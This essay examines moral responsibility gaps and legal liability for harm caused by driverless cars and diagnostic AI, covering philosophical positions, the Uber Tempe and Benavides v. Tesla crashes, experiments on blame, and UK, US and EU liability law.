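In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher presents the argument, if people can trace the harm to someone, that person is responsible and there is no gap; if they cannot, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so demanding a culprit is a mistake.

People accept the second answer when a storm blows down a tree, but here a company released the machine for profit, so the child's family has a better reason to keep asking questions. Tigard's *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) offers them more by treating the demand for answers as a way to locate responsibility. If the manufacturer cannot explain why it tested the sensors only in even light, the family has some evidence of who was careless.

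Porter traces responsibility to the people who chose to delegate, even though they had no control or knowledge at the moment of the harm. She first asks whether the harm is attributable to someone, so that others can judge that person morally for it. She thinks it is attributable both to whoever hands the task to the machine on the spot and to those who designed and approved the machine for that task. She then asks whether these people deserve blame. They do if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify imposing that risk.

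Di Nucci makes a similar point with the example of hospital managers who must divide a budget between treatments for different illnesses. If they would be responsible for the decision had they made it themselves, it is hard to see why handing it to a machine should relieve them of that responsibility.

This is the most convincing reply about blame because it focuses on a decision that people actually made. It is less convincing about Jacinta, who delegated the driving but could not test the sensors and relied on others' assurance that they worked. Most of the responsibility should go to people who could have investigated the risk. If they did so carefully and had a good enough reason to release the car, it seems right that nobody is to blame, but the child's family still needs an explanation and money for treatment.

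### Taking responsibility

Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can fill the responsibility gap by choosing to, an idea he develops in a book (Kiener 2025). He thinks a person can make herself answerable for harm an AI system has caused by taking responsibility for it, even after it has happened, just as she can give permission by consenting. He rejects Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's earlier proposal that a commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener is right to ask for less, because volunteering to take the blame for a killing does not make an officer guilty of it, though she can still promise to explain it.

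If taking responsibility is voluntary, the people with the most to explain may not volunteer, or may persuade a junior employee to do it. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm.

Kiener's book also defends "strict moral answerability", which would not depend on fault. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. If the driver has something to answer for, so does the company whose car hit the child in Jacinta's case, however careful it was. The company could answer for the harm only if it had kept records of what the car detected and when.

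*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) recommends that people share responsibility when a radiologist has to defer to a program she cannot understand. This is fairer than holding her solely responsible, but each person could then assume that someone else will speak to the patient. A hospital could avoid this by deciding in advance who will do so.

### Designing for human control

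Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that engineers should prevent responsibility gaps by keeping machines under meaningful human control. Their account has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand what it can do and recognize her own responsibility for its effects.

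*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) applies this approach to cars. Neither condition requires a human at the wheel, so a driverless taxi could meet both if it slowed down near schools and a competent engineer had approved how it did so. Jacinta's car had a person inside but still fails, because it handed control to someone who could not use it in time.

Designers can act on this approach before anyone is hurt, which is mostly not true of the arguments about blame. But it doesn't settle whose reasons the car should track when a passenger is in a hurry and a pedestrian wants more room. Even designers who understand the system well will also fail to foresee some harms.

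### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher thinks people should sometimes accept a responsibility gap. He argues from tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients fails the other whatever she does. She may blame herself for years, and the dead patient's family may blame her too. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare people that distress, but only if they did not then insist on holding someone responsible for the result.

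One objection is that somebody still decides to use the machine. Danaher replies that this decision can be blameless even when the tragic choice leaves a moral stain, much as two sides in a dispute can reasonably appoint an arbitrator without being responsible for the ruling. Another objection is that companies could use machines to hide their part in a harm. His example is Facebook, which appealed to the complexity of its advertising system after the system had helped advertisers reach antisemites. He answers that people should decide openly and beforehand whether a choice is really tragic, and that social insurance could compensate anyone harmed unexpectedly.

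The argument works best for choices like the tunnel problem, but even there, delegation mostly shifts the burden to whoever tells the machine how to choose. That person makes the tragic choice for every future case at once. She may find it easier because she never meets the victims, but it isn't clear that this is an improvement.

The table applies each position to Jacinta's car and Ruth's diagnosis, assuming that nobody was negligent unless the table says otherwise.

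| Position | Jacinta's car | Ruth's missed disease |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody is to blame if the failure was unpredictable | Nobody is to blame, because the programmer could not prevent every error |
| Sparrow | Those who deployed the car, since it has no aims of its own | Those who deployed the software, for the same reason |
| Tigard | Nobody, so blame would be misplaced | Nobody, so blame would be misplaced |
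| Porter | Attributable to Jacinta and the car's makers, who are to blame only if the risk was unjustified | Attributable to the clinic and the software's makers, on the same terms |
| Kiener | The manufacturer owes the family an explanation | The clinic and the software company owe Ruth one |
| Santoni de Sio and colleagues | The designers, for a handover that could not work | The clinic, if nobody there understood how often the software misses disease |
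| Danaher | No welcome gap, since failing to see a child is not a tragic choice | No welcome gap in a missed finding, though setting the threshold may involve a tragic choice |

The risk is easier to justify to Ruth than to the child. Ruth stood to benefit from the screening, could have refused it, and might otherwise have had no examination. The child gained nothing from Jacinta's journey and had no say in it. The clinic owed Ruth a warning that the software misses some cases, and if it never gave her one, it is to blame for that even though nobody was at fault for the diagnosis.

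### The moral crumple zone

When a delegated decision causes harm, people often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator, who had little real control, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

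In the best-known driving example, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention.

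The investigators also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally recognized the danger, it delayed braking for a second because it was designed to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, reduced the crew from two people to one, and rarely checked recordings of whether its drivers were watching the road.

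Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a clear duty and could have braked. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never requires intervention, and Uber made her attention the main safeguard against its software's mistakes. The managers who removed the second person had more time to think about the risk than she did. Yet prosecutors charged only her and decided not to charge the company. On Porter's account, the death is attributable to both Vasquez and Uber, and the company's decisions deserve at least as much blame as hers.

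A doctor who signs off a machine's readings is in a similar position. If she has time to look at a scan and misses an obvious tumour, she is to blame whatever the software reported. But in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the software's suggestion was wrong. A hospital that knows this and still gives her hundreds of readings to sign a day should expect her to miss some of the software's mistakes. Her signature would then make her a convenient person to blame without doing much to protect patients.

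### Whom people blame

Experiments partly support Elish. In a 2020 study of crashes in which a human and an automated car shared control, Edmond Awad and other researchers found that people blamed the human more than the car when both had made mistakes. The researchers warned that the public might therefore react too little to faults in the cars.

People can blame doctors more for a mistake if they disagreed with a machine. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it and 56% if the radiologist had not used AI. This is partly reasonable, because a warning gives a doctor a chance to look again. But a radiologist who expects to be blamed this way has a reason to follow the software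 even when she thinks it is wrong, which makes her less useful as a check on it.

People also blame machines. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) presented Sparrow's bombing case to participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. They were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found the same tendency with a much simpler system that warns drivers of danger. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, although they regarded both kinds of system as tools.

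These results suggest that a company can benefit whether people blame the human operator or the machine, because neither response directs much attention to the people who chose the design. All of the results come from imagined cases, and they don't show who deserves blame.

### Whether better machine ethics would narrow the gap

The Andersons' explicit principles might narrow the gap, because investigators could find out who approved a principle and how the machine applied it. Suppose a medical program accepts a patient's refusal of treatment and she dies. Her family can learn that the program relied on a score rating her refusal as fully autonomous, and can ask the person who entered the score why they chose it. Explicit principles would make this harm easier to explain than Ruth's, where the software's reasons are hard to recover from its weights.

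A language model helps less, because the reasons it gives may have played no part in its decision. *Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026) argues that being answerable requires sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards, and that care robots are still limited in these respects. If a machine gives a fluent justification without meeting these requirements, a family could accept it when they ought to be questioning the manufacturer.

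Better ethical decision-making by machines could also widen the responsibility gap by making people more willing to hand over decisions. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026), a conceptual paper, warns that people who see a machine as an agent may excuse a harmful result by saying "the system decided", for example after following a doubtful diagnosis. A program that discussed a patient's values sensitively would probably encourage this more than one that only printed a probability.

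On Porter's view, blame would remain as machines took on more choices, but more of it would depend on decisions made long before the harm. Those decisions are harder for outsiders to see. *Find the Gap* (2024) recommends focusing less on blame for the past and more on making the people behind a system answer to those it affects, so that they act better in future. In the child's case, the manufacturer would have to explain the sensor failure to the family and then show that it had fixed the fault in its other cars.

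## Who is legally liable for driverless cars and diagnostic machines

A victim can be compensated even when there is a responsibility gap, but whether she is depends on what she has to prove. If software made the decision that harmed her, her claim will usually rest on negligence, strict product liability or professional malpractice.

### What the victim must prove

To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken, and injured her as a result. Jacinta's car hit a child after striped shadows delayed its sensors, so the child's family might argue that the manufacturer should have tested the sensors in that kind of light. The evidence would be in the manufacturer's files. If the tests were as careful as anyone could expect, the claim would fail.

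The family could argue instead that the car itself drove carelessly. In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors on this basis after a collision with a Cruise test car in San Francisco. The company accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied liability, and the two sides settled before a court ruled. According to a 2026 advisory in the National Law Review, scholars are still debating a "reasonable computer driver" standard.

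Under strict product liability, a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. American law recognizes three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, such as one faulty sensor; design defects, which affect every unit; and failures to warn. Design defects matter most for software because every copy is the same. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

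Even under strict liability, an injured patient has to show that the product was defective. In the hypothetical case of Ruth, the software that wrongly found her eyes healthy worked as its maker intended, and a single wrong answer doesn't prove that such a program is defective. She would have to find a fault in the design or in what the maker told the clinic. If there was none, she might get no compensation.

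Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Doctors are usually judged against what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, and other doctors testify about what that is. Software has no medical licence, so a patient diagnosed by software without a doctor's involvement would normally sue the maker over its product, or the clinic for choosing or using it carelessly.

### Britain's insurers pay first

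Britain separates compensating the victim from working out who was at fault. Truck and Bus Builder's *The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2025) explains that a 2018 Act made the insurer liable for damage that an automated vehicle causes. The victim doesn't need to prove a defect. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The child's family could claim from the insurer of Jacinta's car and leave any dispute about the sensors to the insurer.

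The 2024 Act adds a requirement that every authorized vehicle have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, which is responsible for the way it drives (Shakespeare Martineau, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). A vehicle that travels with nobody ready to take control must also have a licensed operator to oversee it.

A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she is not criminally liable for how the car drives, with some exceptions. Movemnt's *Will the Automated Vehicles Act bring scalable vehicle autonomy within sight* gives one such exception, a user who recklessly refuses to take over when the car prompts her to. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Jacinta had no time to take over, so she would presumably keep her immunity. This immunity makes it harder to use the person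 in the car as a moral crumple zone.

The scheme is largely untried. According to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, most of the 2024 Act needs secondary legislation before it takes effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### American state law and California's notices

In the United States, injury claims depend mainly on state law. The National Law Review advisory says that the vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of its driving software or a remote operator could be at fault for a level 4 crash. At level 3, a late request to take over could expose both the manufacturer and the person in the driver's seat to a claim. Some carmakers have retreated from level 3 because of this risk, so liability can hold back automation however good a machine's ethical decisions are.

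States also influence how much money is available to compensate injured people. California, Nevada and Arizona require more than $5 million of insurance for driverless testing, according to the advisory. A Utah bill listed in an ASA newsletter would limit damages for losses such as pain and suffering to $450,000 in crashes involving autonomous vehicles. The limit would make the cars cheaper to operate, partly by reducing compensation for the most seriously injured people.

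Police officers in California who stopped a driverless car for a traffic offence used to have no driver to cite. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) allows an officer to tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

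A notice carries no fine, as Wheelfront points out, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it fails to correct the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). For a company with thousands of cars, this threat is probably a stronger incentive than a traffic fine. The notice doesn't directly help an injured person, who still has to bring her own claim.

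The notices may be most useful for harms that crash claims miss. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 federal regulators warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. If a car blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, her family may find it very hard to prove that she would have lived without the delay, but the state can act against the company without that proof. California also requires companies to provide an emergency hotline and be able to move their vehicles within two minutes of an official request.

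### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress has not passed a law on liability for driverless cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, a documented argument that their vehicles are safe. It would also override state bans on making or selling vehicles that have a safety case. As introduced, the bill would not create new liability rules or protect companies that comply with it from lawsuits. According to PRIA, which tracks bills, it would preserve state insurance and common-law liability rules, among others.

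A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, although she still expected both parties to agree on a law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the full committee had not reached agreement by mid-June. It had passed a broader motor vehicle bill without any major provisions on driverless cars.

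Legislation on autonomous lorries has made more progress. In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would require manufacturers to show that their autonomous lorries are at least as safe as vehicles with human drivers. In July the Transportation Secretary asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, but it isn't clear whether he meant it to override those on injury claims.

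### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on automated driving concerns driver assistance. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

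Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road the whole time. In August 2025 a Miami jury still found Tesla 33% responsible, after hearing arguments that the company should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot and given them better warnings. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the awards as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensatory damages.

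The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Business groups want the court to reject any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

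The argument about who was primarily responsible is weaker than it sounds, because McGee's carelessness explains why he should pay most of the compensation but doesn't show that Tesla behaved well. The argument about non-standard features is more serious, since a jury can find fault with almost any product by comparing it with an ideal design. Whatever the appeal court decides, the case is only an indirect guide to driverless cars, because a driverless taxi has no driver to bear two thirds of the responsibility, as McGee did.

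### When a doctor follows, overrides or never sees the result

In medicine, a claim depends heavily on what the doctor did with the software's answer. The table shows the most likely claims under ordinary negligence and product liability rules.

| What happened | Who would probably face a claim | What the patient would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed a wrong result | The doctor or her employer, and perhaps the maker | A competent doctor would have noticed the mistake, or the software was defective |
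| The doctor overrode a correct result | The doctor or her employer | A competent doctor would not have dismissed the result |
| The software flagged a disease but nobody read the alert | The hospital | A reasonable hospital would have made sure someone read it |
| The software decided and no doctor saw the case | The maker or the clinic | The software was defective, or the clinic chose or used it carelessly |

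Few judges have had to decide such cases. In a 2024 review, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found only 51 American court cases in which software was involved in a physical injury, and hardly any of them concerned modern AI.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest how real juries might judge doctors who use AI. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the advice was standard, people judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted it. When the advice was unusual, they did not judge her similarly more favourably for rejecting it and giving standard treatment.

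This suggests that jurors may treat the machine's advice as evidence of what a reasonable doctor would do. The experiment by Bernstein and colleagues is consistent with this, since people were harsher on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had caught. But jurors in a real case would also hear experts and a judge's instructions, which might change their minds.

In many American states, the maker of a drug or device meets its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient what they need to know. That defence makes little sense if the software reports directly to the patient. Federal approval can also block many claims under state law, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but that case concerned the FDA's strictest form of approval. LumineticsCore, the eye-screening software, went through a different procedure, so its maker is less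 certain to have the same protection.

Some makers accept liability voluntarily. The company behind LumineticsCore does so by contract, and Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for its prescription program in Utah. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance. Developers are in the best position to prevent errors, and a clinic is more likely to buy software that doesn't expose it to claims it can't control. However, a contract with the clinic may only settle who pays once the patient has a valid claim, so Ruth would still need one.

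### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new rules make it easier to bring claims against software makers. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether built into a car or run in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

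The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets help with the evidence. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents in a form that is easy to understand, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to.
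- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

If the case is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The child's family would not have to explain how a neural network confused a shadow with a child. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

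The directive also addresses Matthias's worry about machines that learn. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), countries may remove this defence; Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

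A case like *Benavides* could also end differently in Europe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse in concentration, and a third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a court found the driver assistance defective, the victims could claim all their compensation from the manufacturer instead of a third of it. But they would be unlikely to receive anything like $200 million in punitive damages, which most European legal systems don't award.

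The new rules may also cover older cars. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), existing products can come under them if substantially modified after the start date, and a software update can count as such a modification. To count, the update must generally change the car's performance or purpose in a way its maker did not foresee in the first risk assessment, and must also create or increase a danger.

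The directive depends on national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them. Reed Smith's survey in late summer 2026 found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as a sensor supplier. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

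The new rules also do little for someone with a claim against a clinic or doctor. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove negligence by users of AI as well as its makers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Ruth's claim against her clinic would therefore depend on ordinary national law.

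### Whether a moral choice can be a design defect

A company's choice about how to divide risk is part of its product's design, so a victim can attack it like any other part. Suppose a company's cars pass cyclists 10 million times a year, and leaving more room would add five seconds to each pass. At the federal values from 2015, $13.30 for an hour of travel and $9.4 million for preventing a death, the delay would cost

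10,000,000 × 5 / 3,600 × $13.30 ≈ $185,000 a year

If the extra room prevented one death every 20 years, it would be worth $470,000 a year. An injured cyclist could argue that the wider gap was a reasonable alternative design and that the narrower one was defective. Judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947. Under his test, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity.

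However, a company that writes down such a sum may be worse off in front of an American jury. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, and criticized the company for balancing lives against profits. The jury had awarded $125 million. In 2000 the economist W. Kip Viscusi reported an experiment in which nearly 500 mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had analysed costs and benefits before choosing a design. Putting a higher value on life did not help the company, and could lead to larger awards.

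This is a problem for explicit ethical agents. The Andersons wanted machines with principles that people could inspect, but a victim's lawyer can also inspect those principles and show them to a jury. A car that learned from recordings of human drivers how much room to leave may divide risk less fairly, but it would have no formula for the lawyer to show. European law reduces this incentive to leave principles unwritten, because a court can require a company to compile evidence that it has not yet documented, and a refusal counts against the company.

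A rule for unavoidable crashes would be harder to challenge in court. In the tunnel problem, the child's family could argue that the car should have swerved, but the passenger's family could have sued if it had. A court that asks for a reasonable alternative design might conclude that there wasn't one. The European standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so the passenger's preference alone could not justify a rule that always put her first. The Moral Machine's results would not settle the matter either, because what the public is entitled to expect is a legal judgement and may differ from what most participants chose on the website.

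Clear public rules give a company more protection. German law forbids a driverless car to weigh people by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash. If a family complained that a car had not favoured their child because she was young, the manufacturer could reply that the law required this, which is a defence under the directive. If the car had favoured someone because of age, the victim could argue that it broke a mandatory safety rule and that the court should presume a defect. The defence would not cover choices that the law leaves open, such as how close to pass a cyclist.

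A court has already overturned something very like a diagnostic threshold. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma after eye doctors did not test her for it until she was 32. Doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington held the doctors negligent even though they had followed their profession's standard, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. By the formula for decision thresholds, testing at a risk of one in 25,000 makes sense only if a missed case is at least 24,999 times as bad as an unnecessary test. The decision was unusual, and the court took little account of what would happen to healthy people with suspicious results.

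Diagnostic software would make this kind of claim easier to bring because it can record both the patient's estimated risk and the threshold. A patient whom the software sent home with a 10% risk of cancer could point out that a 5% threshold would have caught the cancer. The maker could reply that the lower threshold would have sent many more healthy people for biopsies. A regulator's approval would help the maker, but under the directive it would be a complete defence only if the law had required the threshold that caused the harm.

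A missed cancer can lead to a large award, but few people sue over a false alarm, and under the directive, anxiety counts only if it is medically recognized damage to health. Suppose a miss costs the maker $200,000 on average and a false alarm costs $500. The maker would minimize its costs by flagging every patient whose chance of cancer is above 500 / (500 + 200,000), or about 0.25%. A patient who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm would want a threshold of 5%. Liability can therefore push a company towards overdiagnosis, although hospitals that have to pay for the extra appointments will push the other way.

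Liability also does little to reward fairness between patients. Discrimination alone does not create liability, so if a program is wrong more often about one group, a patient can claim under the directive only if she is injured and can connect the injury to a defect. She may have a claim under equality law, but she would first need to know how the program treats other people.

Explaining the threshold to patients and letting them choose it would be more ethical and might also be safer legally. In Britain, since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would think significant. The chance that a program has wrongly cleared them could well be such a risk. A signed form would not remove the maker's liability in Europe, because the directive does not let companies exclude it by contract. But a court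 would have less reason to call a 10% threshold unsafe if the patient had understood it and chosen it herself.
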